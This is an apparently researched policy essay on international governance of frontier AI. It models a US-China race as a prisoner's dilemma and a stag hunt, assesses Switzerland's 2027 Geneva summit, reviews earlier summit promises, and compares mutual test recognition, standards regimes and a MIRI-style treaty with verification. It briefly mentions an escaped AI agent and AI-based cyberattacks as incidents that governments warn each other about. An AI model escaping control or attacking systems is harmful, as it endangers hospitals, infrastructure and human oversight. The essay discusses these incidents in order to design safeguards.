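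OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. A company that wants to be careful has an honest reason to ask for such rules, because they would slow its American competitors too. Large companies may also have a commercial motive, since they can afford compliance better than small ones, and one federal law might replace stricter state laws. Congress can impose such rules on companies in the United States, but no authority can impose them on the United States and China.

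### Why both sides might race

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make this problem more precise. Suppose each government can either restrain its developers, for example by making them finish safety tests before they train a more capable model, or let them race. The numbers in the table are invented and show how much each government values each outcome, with the American value first in each cell.

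| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining its developers and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both countries race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both restrained their developers.

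The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Promises and greater trust would not solve it, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would have the most to gain from racing.

American leaders often talk as if AI were a winner-take-all race. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on 20 November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Someone who believes this would value racing alone very highly. But in the same press conference he suggested that the United States and China could set up joint safeguards, so he apparently doesn't think that every form of cooperation would make America lose its lead.

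### How inspection or an accident could change the choice

Now suppose that inspectors have a 60% chance of catching a government that secretly races, early enough for the other to start racing too. Both then get 1. If the inspectors miss it, the cheater still gets 5 and the other side 0. The average results are:

cheater: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6

other side: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

| | China restrains | China races |
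|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.6 |
| United States races | 2.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains, the United States now does better by restraining too, scoring 3 instead of 2.6. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, scoring 1 instead of 0.6. Either mutual restraint or a race can therefore last. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who may each run off after a hare.

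Trust now matters. Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint is the better choice if:

3*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) > 2.6*p* + 1(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to *p* > 0.5, so each government must think it more likely than not that the other will restrain itself. With a 75% chance of detection, a *p* above 0.2 is enough. If the chance of detection is below 50%, restraint is not worthwhile even with complete trust. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation, but weak inspection may achieve nothing.

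A serious accident could also turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, even without inspectors. Suppose it convinced both governments that a race by one country would cost each of them 2.5 in expected damage, and that a race by both would cost each of them 3. Subtracting these losses from the first table gives:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | −2.5, 2.5 |
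| United States races | 2.5, −2.5 | −2, −2 |

Racing alone now brings 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint. But a government that expects the other to race still prefers to race, because racing brings −2 and restraint brings −2.5. It already faces most of the danger, and racing at least keeps it from falling behind. If the second racer added more than 1 to the damage, each government would restrain whatever the other did. The familiar argument that stopping is pointless because the other side will build it anyway therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds.

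The accidents of 2026 do not seem to have changed the calculation this much. They caused limited damage, and the United States and China responded with a hotline while continuing to compete. An accident can even make cooperation less likely if each side blames the other. Bessent attributes AI-based attacks mostly to Chinese models and concludes that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. A serious attack might therefore make the United States more determined to race, unless both governments could agree on its cause.

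### What the tables leave out

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish later what the other does now. Trump and Xi, for example, held three summits in 2026 before the one planned for Miami. Under the first table, a government that breaks a promise gains 2 once, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the other side then races forever, the cheater loses 2 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. Restraint can last if both governments value the next round at least half as much as the present one. This gives some hope, but not if a government thinks the winner of the race will win for good, because it then expects no later rounds.

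The United States leads China in AI and can also slow it down. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The new American restrictions target both sources and, according to A News, have slowed the development of some Chinese models. American officials may prefer holding China back to joint restraint, while Chinese officials may suspect that any proposal for a pause is meant to preserve the American lead.

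The restrictions could also make a later agreement harder to verify. Trump acknowledges that China will develop its own chips if America refuses to supply them, and Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips. Outsiders probably know less about the number and location of Chinese-made chips than about the chips they sell to China.

Neither country is a single actor, although the tables treat each as one. American companies race each other as well as China, and Bessent has disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. The Democrats will control Congress from January, and one of their members, Yassamin Ansari, already wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Chinese officials also have domestic politics to consider, since Xi faces an important party congress in 2027 and wants stable relations before it.

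Governments can choose restraint on some AI issues while racing on others. Warning a rival about an escaped AI agent gives away little and can prevent a crisis, so it may be worthwhile even for governments that distrust each other. Limiting the training of the next model is harder because either side could lose its position. The United States and China have made progress on warnings but none on limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead leaves him freer to approve talks, but Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

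### If neither power joins

In New Delhi, Swiss President Guy Parmelin warned against an AI monopoly or duopoly. He said other countries, including India, South Korea, France and Switzerland, had to organise themselves and create global governance. Such a group could begin with tasks that need no American or Chinese permission. Its members could test open-weight models together, which would cover much of what Chinese developers release. They could also set up staffed contact points for incidents, which Australia lacked in 2026, and share the warnings they receive.

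A group could also bargain better with developers. A company can ignore Switzerland alone, but the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Switzerland together have more than 750 million inhabitants, many of them wealthy customers. If all of them asked for the same safety evaluation before a model's launch, a developer would have a strong reason to provide it, and people elsewhere might also benefit through the Brussels effect.

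Some of these countries also supply chipmaking equipment and memory that the United States and China need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies provide other essential equipment and memory. In theory, their governments could make sales depend on cooperation with inspectors. But these supplies are most useful as a reason to include the group in negotiations, because an embargo would hurt the suppliers and probably provoke a much larger trade dispute than any fine under the AI Act would.

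The risk of retaliation is one reason to doubt that a group would hold together. Trump could offer one member lower tariffs or early access to a model if it left, and a government with a struggling export industry might accept. American officials can also keep new models in the United States, as Britain found in September. According to Global Times, Trump has said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he follows through, foreign inspectors will be able to reach fewer of the machines that run frontier models.

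A group without the two powers could also do very little about a race between them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is sometimes cited as a model for acting without the great powers. The United States, China and Russia never joined, yet more than 160 countries gave up these weapons, and the United States restricted its own use for some years. But those countries had mines to give up, whereas most members of an AI group would have no frontier developer to restrain. The few developers they do have, such as Mistral, might fall further behind if restrained. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have also left the landmine treaty since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because they decided that they could not do without a weapon their neighbour used.

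These objections are strong against a group that tries to slow frontier AI development by itself, but much weaker against one that collects and shares information. Members could start with warnings and joint tests, where they lose little if the United States and China stay away, and postpone common limits until at least one of the two is interested. They might also find partners below the federal level in the United States. The Californian state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could build trust and institutions first while Washington moved slowly. California has most of the leading American laboratories and a law that already requires them to report incidents, although Congress could still override it.

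## What can Switzerland achieve as host and mediator?

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. As host, it can shape the agenda, the guest list and the first draft of a declaration. But it has no large frontier developer, no law on frontier models and no government institute that tests them, so it has little to trade in a negotiation. Four earlier summits and Switzerland's long record of hosting other countries' talks show fairly well what a host can do.

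### Theme, guests and budget

The Swiss government announced its plans for the 2027 Geneva AI Summit on 12 August 2026. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority allows discussion of frontier oversight but does not commit anyone to it.

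The Federal Council also appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its Delegate. She coordinates the preparations and is supposed to attract prominent participants and suggest results. Gianotti, a physicist, was Director-General of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She knows how to keep governments paying for shared science over many years. Cooperation on AI will be harder because frontier developers keep much of their work secret, whereas physicists at CERN want to publish what they find.

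Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, whose department leads the preparations, said in July that he wanted to invite heads of state and government from the earlier host countries (Britain, South Korea, France and India) and from Switzerland's neighbours, according to cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*. From other countries he mainly wants the ministers responsible for AI, because he hopes for "concrete results". This plan would leave Trump and Xi off the list of leaders, although a promise from either would matter more than any other made at the summit.

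Officials had earlier given a more practical reason for inviting ministers. They expected a summit of leaders to cost several million francs more, largely for security. This estimate comes from UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, draft papers that Rösti's department and the foreign ministry wrote for the Federal Council in June and December 2025 and that became public under freedom of information law. Some details have changed since. The departments planned about CHF 5 million for a meeting of ministers and put Britain's costs for its 2023 summit at about CHF 43 million. The official estimate for Geneva is now about CHF 6 million.

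The draft budget of December 2025 allotted CHF 85,000, less than 2% of the total, to about five working groups for preparing the content, and CHF 375,000 to lunches and coffee breaks. This somewhat understates the resources for content because the budget contains no line for officials' salaries, and diplomacy consists mostly of their time. Even so, the members of parliament asking for more resources seem to have a point.

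The departments wanted outside partners to contribute about CHF 2 million. Under the draft terms, a sponsor that paid at least CHF 250,000 would get a speaker on a panel in the official programme and two places at a dinner for executives. The Federal Council has since promised that financial contributions will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. A panel seat would give a sponsor much less influence than a veto over a declaration, but the promise would be easier to believe if the government ruled out sponsorship by developers that the declaration might affect.

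### Why the government wanted the summit

UVEK and EDA gave the Federal Council domestic and diplomatic reasons for hosting a summit. They wanted to present Switzerland as a strong location for AI research and business, and to encourage small and medium-sized companies to use AI. They also saw Switzerland as a bridge-builder between rival powers. A small exporting country depends on common rules more than a large one does, and the departments hoped the summit would help create some.

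They were also worried about Geneva. They wrote that UN headquarters was trying to move important parts of digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York. Governments in the Gulf and Europe were trying to attract international organisations to their own cities, and the new American administration's policies were shrinking the organisations in Geneva. A summit would give the city a role in a field where the need for cooperation was growing.

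Switzerland had to compete for the summit. The series has no formal procedure for choosing a host, but the current host has a large say in who comes next, so Swiss officials courted India for more than a year. In December 2025 they still had no official answer and knew of rival candidates. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that Geneva had been chosen.

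These motives affect what the government will regard as a success. A well-attended summit with a friendly declaration would be enough to advertise Swiss innovation and maintain Geneva's standing in diplomacy, but it would do little for safety unless the participants also agreed on something that others could check afterwards. Rösti said in July that he would regret it if the risks of AI were the main message at the end of the summit.

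### The dispute over ambition

In autumn 2026, Linda De Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National Council, together with 14 co-signatories, submitted a motion called "International rules for severe AI risks". It would instruct the Federal Council to use the summit to start an international process towards the most ambitious binding agreement possible on controlling severe risks from especially capable AI. The Federal Council opposes the motion but partly shares its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

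The Federal Council is willing to accept the separate cross-party motions on minimum standards for extreme risks, which would base the standards on models' capabilities and effects. The motions also ask the Council to strengthen Swiss technical infrastructure and to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. cash.ch reports that the Council gave no reasons for accepting them.

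The government probably distinguishes between the two proposals because of the treaty. States can adopt minimum standards voluntarily, whereas De Ventura's process would aim at obligations under international law. But the cross-party sponsors also want verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. The Federal Council may therefore have accepted a text that it interprets less strictly than the sponsors do.

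Rösti's goal is a joint declaration that countries would develop further a year later, when the United Arab Emirates host the summit. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) quotes him as saying that he does not want to promise too much. He still favours minimal governance and certification by the industry, and he argues that Swiss direct democracy can cushion risks without too much regulation. That may be true of gradual changes, such as the effect of AI on schools or jobs, because voters have time to react, but a referendum offers no protection against an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

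The American position better justifies his caution. The White House rejects global governance of AI, and a host that insisted on a treaty might lose the American signature. "It is clear that the USA will not wait for Switzerland," Rösti said in July, though he thinks Switzerland has considerable influence in business and research. De Ventura's motion, however, calls for a process to begin and would not require an American signature in June. The United States could join later or stay out. The disagreement is over whether a treaty that the United States may never join is worth the effort and the risk of annoying Washington.

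Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council who co-wrote the cross-party motions, believes that the government is becoming more ambitious. In his Inside IT column, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, he writes that the Federal Council was hesitant at first but is now keen on the idea. Andrey wants his motion to look successful, but the government's willingness to accept it supports his view.

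A motion binds the Federal Council only if both chambers of parliament accept it. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no report of a vote on De Ventura's motion or the cross-party ones. If the National Council votes in the winter session, the Council of States will probably not follow before March. That would leave about three months before the summit, which is very little time to negotiate standards with dozens of countries. The motions are therefore useful mainly as political pressure now.

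### What earlier summits promised and delivered

Each earlier host steered the summit series towards its own interests. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* associates Bletchley Park with existential risk, Seoul with innovation and security, Paris with the economy and society, and New Delhi with development and inclusion. Switzerland could likewise make frontier risks the central focus again.

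At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The number of signatories has since grown, to 86 countries in New Delhi, but the declarations have moved away from frontier risks. The promises made around these summits are a better guide to what Geneva might achieve than the declarations are.

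| Summit | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Experts will regularly summarise the science of advanced AI | Kept; the second full International AI Safety Report appeared in 2026 |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Leading developers will let governments test new models | Partly kept; access is voluntary, and Britain's came into doubt in September 2026 |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI institutes will work together | Kept; ten members launched a network that November |
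| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies will publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit | Partly kept; most did, but several missed the deadline |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU will work on common thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Not kept; Paris produced no common thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | Governments, foundations and companies will fund AI in the public interest | Started; the new foundation Current AI had initial commitments of $400 million |
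| New Delhi, 2026 | Countries will work voluntarily towards more trustworthy and energy-efficient AI | Too vague to check |

The New Delhi declaration also expressed the hope that AI would become more democratic and benefit the economy and society, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Keine Regulierung von KI gefordert* (2026). Nobody could check in 2027 whether a government had broken such a promise.

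Governments kept the promises that someone led and was willing to fund. Britain provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report and financed its own institute. Other governments could set up institutes without a treaty, and companies could write their own safety frameworks, as several already had. The thresholds for severe risk, by contrast, required 27 countries and the EU to agree on a difficult scientific and political question in the nine months before the Paris summit, whose host had other priorities.

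The results from Seoul also show that a summit's value depends little on the rank of its guests. UVEK and EDA's drafts describe Seoul as more modest than Bletchley or Paris and note that it attracted much less attention. Yet it led to the network of AI institutes and to the companies' safety frameworks, some of which developers still use. Rösti's preference for ministers over presidents is therefore defensible, provided that officials prepare the ministers' texts well beforehand.

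His plan to develop the declaration a year later is riskier. Switzerland will not control the agenda in 2028, and the Emirates may want a summit about investment. The subject may also have changed by then. An expert study published before a UN meeting in July 2026 found that the capability of AI models could double every four to seven months, according to Deutschlandfunk's *UNO-Generalsekretär Guterres warnt vor "unregulierter KI"* (2026). Over twelve months, that means:

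2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

If the estimate is right, models will be three to eight times as capable on the experts' measure when governments return to the text. In Geneva, governments would do better to agree on a few steps, each with a deadline in 2027 and a named government or organisation responsible for it.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN now runs its own process on AI, parts of which also take place in Geneva. Governments agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

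The panel published its first report in early July. According to *Uno*, an article on Persoenlich.com, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States and China have about 90% of the world's capacity. The panel called for models that anyone can download for free. According to an expert study cited by Deutschlandfunk, apparently the same report, most states lack the resources to test AI systems for risks. Even with access to free models, these states would still need staff to test them.

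The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with representatives of more than 170 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres demanded that no company release a system for young people without safety tests and independent monitoring. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes him as saying that "machines can inform, but humans must decide, and answer". He also promised proposals for a fund to help developing countries with AI.

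At the Dialogue, Rösti spoke on behalf of about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired in 2026. He asked for governance that puts people first, rests on human rights and works in practice, according to Blick's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA 2027 aura lieu à Genève*. On the second day, 17 countries and several international organisations presented a coalition to protect children in the age of AI. Switzerland had not joined because Rösti wanted to wait for the Swiss bill on communication platforms, according to Blick's *La Suisse ne veut pas trop de régulation mondiale de l'IA*. If Switzerland waits for its own law before joining a fairly uncontroversial coalition, it will find it difficult to lead on frontier models, where it has no law in preparation.

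Unlike the summits, the Dialogue includes nearly every country, and poor countries have a seat by right. But it is a forum for discussion and cannot impose duties on developers. It also cannot easily exclude a government that wants to block progress. A summit host can invite whom it likes and publish a text that only some of its guests support. The two processes could complement each other if the UN panel described the risks and a smaller group in Geneva agreed on what to do about them.

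The timing makes this possible but also creates competition. The second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, only weeks before the summit. Rösti said New York and Geneva had competed to host the first one, so the worry in the 2025 drafts had a basis. Ministers may be reluctant to cross the Atlantic twice for meetings on the same subject. But Swiss diplomats could use the New York meeting to collect support for a text that ministers would adopt in Geneva.

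### What neutrality and hosting have brought

Switzerland has hosted talks between rivals for generations. A host provides rooms, security and discretion, while a mediator carries messages, suggests compromises and sometimes drafts the text. The American and Chinese talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 seem to have needed only a host, because Biden and Xi had already agreed to hold them when they met in California the previous November. The delegations met for a day and issued no joint statement.

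American and Chinese negotiators returned to Geneva in May 2025, during their tariff dispute. They met at the residence of the Swiss ambassador to the UN and agreed to cut their tariffs on each other's goods by 115 percentage points for 90 days. The meeting was a success for Geneva as a venue, but the next rounds moved to London, Stockholm and Madrid. Hosting also evidently did little to protect Switzerland from American tariffs. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, among the highest for any country, and lowered it to 15% only after months of negotiation.

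The United States has not treated Swiss neutrality as an advantage in AI either. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would leave 18 allies and partners with largely unrestricted access to advanced AI chips, and Switzerland was not among them. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took full effect.

The June 2024 conference on peace in Ukraine is a warning for the AI summit. About 100 delegations came to the Bürgenstock resort, and most supported a joint text. But Switzerland had not invited Russia, and China stayed away. The text showed what many countries wanted, but the conference could not change Russia's conduct in the war. If the Geneva summit agreed on limits for frontier AI without the United States or China, it would have the same problem.

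The United States and China also have less need for a go-between now that they have their own AI dialogue and have announced a direct channel for incidents. Switzerland could still be useful if that channel failed or if trade tensions made direct meetings awkward. Chinese officials reportedly wanted to bring more countries' views into their talks with the Americans, and Geneva would be a convenient place to do that. Switzerland could help in either way even if the summit didn't succeed, and quiet talks might work better away from its thousands of visitors.

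The best Swiss precedent is the Montreux Document on private military companies, another field in which powerful companies worked across borders and the law was unclear. After private security guards killed civilians in Iraq, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led talks on these companies. In September 2008, 17 governments agreed on the document, which sets out the legal duties of states and recommends good practice. The United States and China both supported it, and more than 50 governments now do. Switzerland brought the parties together, helped write the text and continued the work afterwards.

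The Montreux Document is not binding, but it led to stricter oversight of security companies. In 2010, 58 of them signed a code of conduct, and since 2013 an association in Geneva has monitored companies and certified those that meet its standards. This resembles the certification that Rösti wants for AI. The security certification has some force because customers ask for it. The US State Department, for example, has made membership in the association a condition for large security contracts. Certification of AI developers would probably need similar pressure from governments that buy their products, since developers could otherwise ignore it.

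The Montreux Document is only a partial precedent for frontier AI. It mainly restated rules that states had already accepted, such as the Geneva Conventions, and no comparable body of law exists for training or testing AI models. Governments also did not consider competition between security companies vital to national power. Still, the document shows that Switzerland can get the United States and China to support a text on a sensitive industry, if the text is precise and voluntary and does not single out either country.

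### What a host without a developer lacks

When Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit, it was setting up an institute to test frontier models and had persuaded developers to cooperate. Switzerland has nothing similar to offer. It cannot promise that a Swiss company will delay a dangerous model, and it cannot contribute confidential test results or incident reports. If it asks for strict duties on developers, other governments may notice that the duties would place almost no burden on Switzerland.

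To fill part of this gap with expertise, Andrey proposes that the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, a Swiss body that looks for weaknesses in digital products, become an independent AI testing centre whose findings are recognised internationally. His model is the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal laboratory that analyses samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

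A testing centre would be valuable, and Swiss neutrality might help convince both Americans and Chinese of its findings. But the Spiez laboratory matters internationally because a treaty obliges states to accept inspections and inspectors send samples to laboratories they have approved. No treaty obliges OpenAI or a developer in Hangzhou to send a model to a Swiss laboratory. The centre could start with open-weight models, which it can test without permission, and then ask developers for voluntary access to others, as Britain did. Even that would take more staff and computing power than Switzerland has so far devoted to testing frontier models.

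Andrey also compares Geneva with Basel, where banking supervisors have negotiated common standards since the 1970s. Those standards are not legally binding, but many countries have written them into law. Basel shows that a Swiss city can become the permanent home of technical negotiations on a risky industry. But the Basel committee's members included the supervisors of the world's largest banks from the start, and those supervisors could enforce at home what they agreed. In AI, the Commission has such powers, and China and a few American states have others. Swiss officials would host a committee of supervisors but have no AI supervisor of their own to send.

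This weakness could become embarrassing in June. Switzerland could propose that every government name an authority to receive warnings about AI incidents around the clock, which would have spared Australia several days of confusion in 2026. But other delegations could then ask which Swiss authority would receive these warnings, and at present there is no clear answer. The Federal Council could probably name and staff a contact point before the summit without a new law, though exchanging confidential reports would need one. The contact point would cost much less than the summit, and Switzerland could then ask other governments to take a step it had already taken.

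## What form could a workable agreement take?

Governments could rely on each other's tests of frontier models, write common standards into national law or limit dangerous development by treaty. A smaller group could adopt any of these approaches without the United States and China and let them join later.

### Relying on each other's tests

Few people can test a frontier model for serious dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes probably employ only a few hundred full-time staff for this work. A country that built its own team would compete for the same people. Under this design, members would have to share their test results with each other, and an authority would check a partner's result before running its own test.

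Suppose a Californian developer gives the UK AI Security Institute a new model three weeks before release. The institute tests whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. With the developer's consent, it sends its report to the AI Office and to a Swiss authority, which Switzerland would first have to name.

The two recipients would use the report for different decisions. The AI Office must judge whether the developer has met its duties under the AI Act, and it cannot leave that judgement to the British institute. But it could accept the institute's results on cyberattacks as evidence and spend its own time on large-scale manipulation, which the institute did not test. The Swiss authority, which has no comparable duties to enforce, could decide whether federal agencies may use the model and whether to warn hospitals and power companies before release.

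Both would need more than a verdict. Imagine that the model failed all 20 attempts at a dangerous task. Even if it normally succeeded 14% of the time, it would fail 20 times in a row in about one case in 20:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the institute would need about 300 failures, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is also about 0.05. Even that would hold only for the way the institute ran the test, since someone with better prompts or tools might succeed. The three authorities would therefore have to agree on quite detailed terms:

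| Subject | Terms to agree on |
|---|---|
| Common methods | Which dangers to test for; the number of attempts and the computing budget for each; whether safeguards are on or off; how to report uncertainty |
| Access rights | The version that customers will get and one without safeguards; a minimum testing period; notice of later changes; the right to request a repeat |
| Confidentiality | The developer's consent to named recipients; limits on who may read the report and for what purpose; protection from freedom of information requests; an exception for urgent warnings |

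The version matters because a developer may change the model between the test and the release. The institute could compute a short code from the weights it tested, and the code would change if anyone altered them. If the AI Office got the same code from the released model, it would know that the institute had tested those weights.

Members could check each other through peer review. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, already organises such reviews among the bodies that test products. It also forbids countries from repeating each other's tests, a rule that would be unwise for frontier models while testing methods are still immature. The World Internet Conference group treats membership of an international accreditation arrangement as one sign that a country is ready for mutual recognition. But accreditation only shows that a laboratory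 works carefully, and its tests could still miss the danger.

The network of AI institutes could develop the common methods from its three joint exercises. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published exercise after the one in July 2025. Non-members could read public summaries but not confidential reports. The arrangement would fail if developers stopped submitting models, or if the US government told them to stop, as it did in September 2026.

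Relying on another authority's tests could also spread mistakes. If each of two independent tests misses a danger 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time, so an authority that relies on one test gives up a good deal of safety. This is a strong reason for the AI Office to keep repeating some tests, chosen at random, but a weaker one for Switzerland, which has no tests of its own to give up.

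### Common standards, enforced at home

States could instead agree on minimum standards, write them into national law and supervise their own developers. An international body would then check whether each state was doing so. International rules on banking, aviation and money laundering have worked this way for decades, with mixed results.

Members of the Basel Committee have graded each other's banking rules since 2012. They rated Switzerland compliant in 2013, and in 2014 they rated the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades. The EU suffered no penalty. In December 2017 the members settled the last part of Basel III, the capital rules they wrote after the financial crisis, and planned to apply it from 2022. Switzerland applied it in January 2025, Britain postponed it to 2027, and the United States had not finished its rules by the end of 2025. Peer pressure gets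 most of the standards adopted, but slowly, and large members can make exceptions for themselves.

Good rules did not prevent a failure in Switzerland either. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss authorities confirmed that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later they arranged its emergency sale to UBS.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits national aviation authorities and publishes the results. On average, states have put roughly 70% of the audited items into practice. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but countries with large markets can make its standards a condition of entry. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's oversight did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States until September 2023, when Mexico had corrected the faults.

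The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets 40 recommendations against money laundering and puts states with serious weaknesses on a "grey" or "black" list. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% ten years earlier. Results in practice were much worse, and only about one country in ten, for example, was effective at finding out who really owns a company. The lists do put pressure on governments. Grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of GDP on average, according to a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper.

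The threat of losing a market or investors therefore seems to work better than a bad grade. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to build that threat into an International AI Organization. It would work in four steps:

1. The organisation sets standards. In one version, each state must license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
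2. It assesses whether a state has adopted the standards and can enforce them. A state that passes is certified.
3. Certified states refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states chips.
4. A state keeps its certificate only if its own law contains these trade restrictions.

Imposing an international penalty also harms the country that imposes it, so each government hopes that another will do it. The last step is meant to solve this common problem by making the penalty automatic, so that governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues concede that the system could break down if a few important markets left.

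The proposal would also help companies protect their secrets, because national regulators would deal with the developers. OpenAI would not have to admit Chinese inspectors, and a developer in Hangzhou would not have to admit American ones. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf.

The trade penalty would be a serious threat to a small country. A Swiss hearing aid with software based on Apertus, for example, could lose access to the EU market if Switzerland lost its certificate. Applying the same penalty to the United States would require the EU to bar ChatGPT and every product with an American model in its supply chain, including many made in Europe. It is hard to imagine the Commission doing that. The rule would also be difficult to apply, because a program written with the help of an uncertified chatbot may look like any other.

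The proposal covers only civilian AI, so military projects would also escape it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that national AI rules often exclude defence and national security too. A certified state could therefore train a dangerous model for its army without losing its certificate.

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process of creating an international organisation, with governments agreeing on its structure within six months. Three years after the Bletchley Park summit, no such organisation exists. Critics can fairly object that powerful states would keep the standard low and that others would meet it mainly on paper, as many do with the FATF's standards. But even a low minimum would help where there are no rules, and it need not stop a government from being stricter. For example, when an airliner crashed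 in the Sinai desert in 2015 shortly after leaving the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh, Britain stopped all flights to and from the resort's airport on its own authority, although Egypt was a member of ICAO.

### A treaty with inspections

Some researchers think that standards for safer development are not enough and that states must limit development itself. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction through superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council and oblige members to do the following:

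- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP
- keep any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities
- stop research that leads towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect

These limits are far below today's frontier. Training the larger version of Apertus took about six times the maximum. The Swiss universities could train the smaller version again only with approval. People could keep using existing models.

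The coalition would keep chips from non-members and could impose sanctions on them. MIRI's *Summary* says that, as a last resort, the agreement would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Such an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to help avoid.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for inspections, has a mixed record. Its inspectors track nuclear material at the sites that states declare. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991, and many states have since accepted wider inspections. In North Korea, by contrast, the inspectors noticed in 1992 that their samples did not match the government's declaration. But there was no effective response, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from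 the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also lets five nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the two leading powers first.

### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors would look mainly for AI chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and very few factories can make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use external devices that record data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Governments could start using these three soon, while the technical layers still need research.

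| What to check | Possible now or soon | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tracking new advanced chips from the factory | Finding all the chips that companies have already sold or smuggled |
| Data centres | Finding large sites; guarding their gates jointly so that no chips leave unnoticed | Finding small or scattered sites; inferring AI work from power use where a site has different kinds of chips |
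| Training runs | Declarations, interviews and whistleblowers | Proving what the chips computed without exposing the model, data or code |
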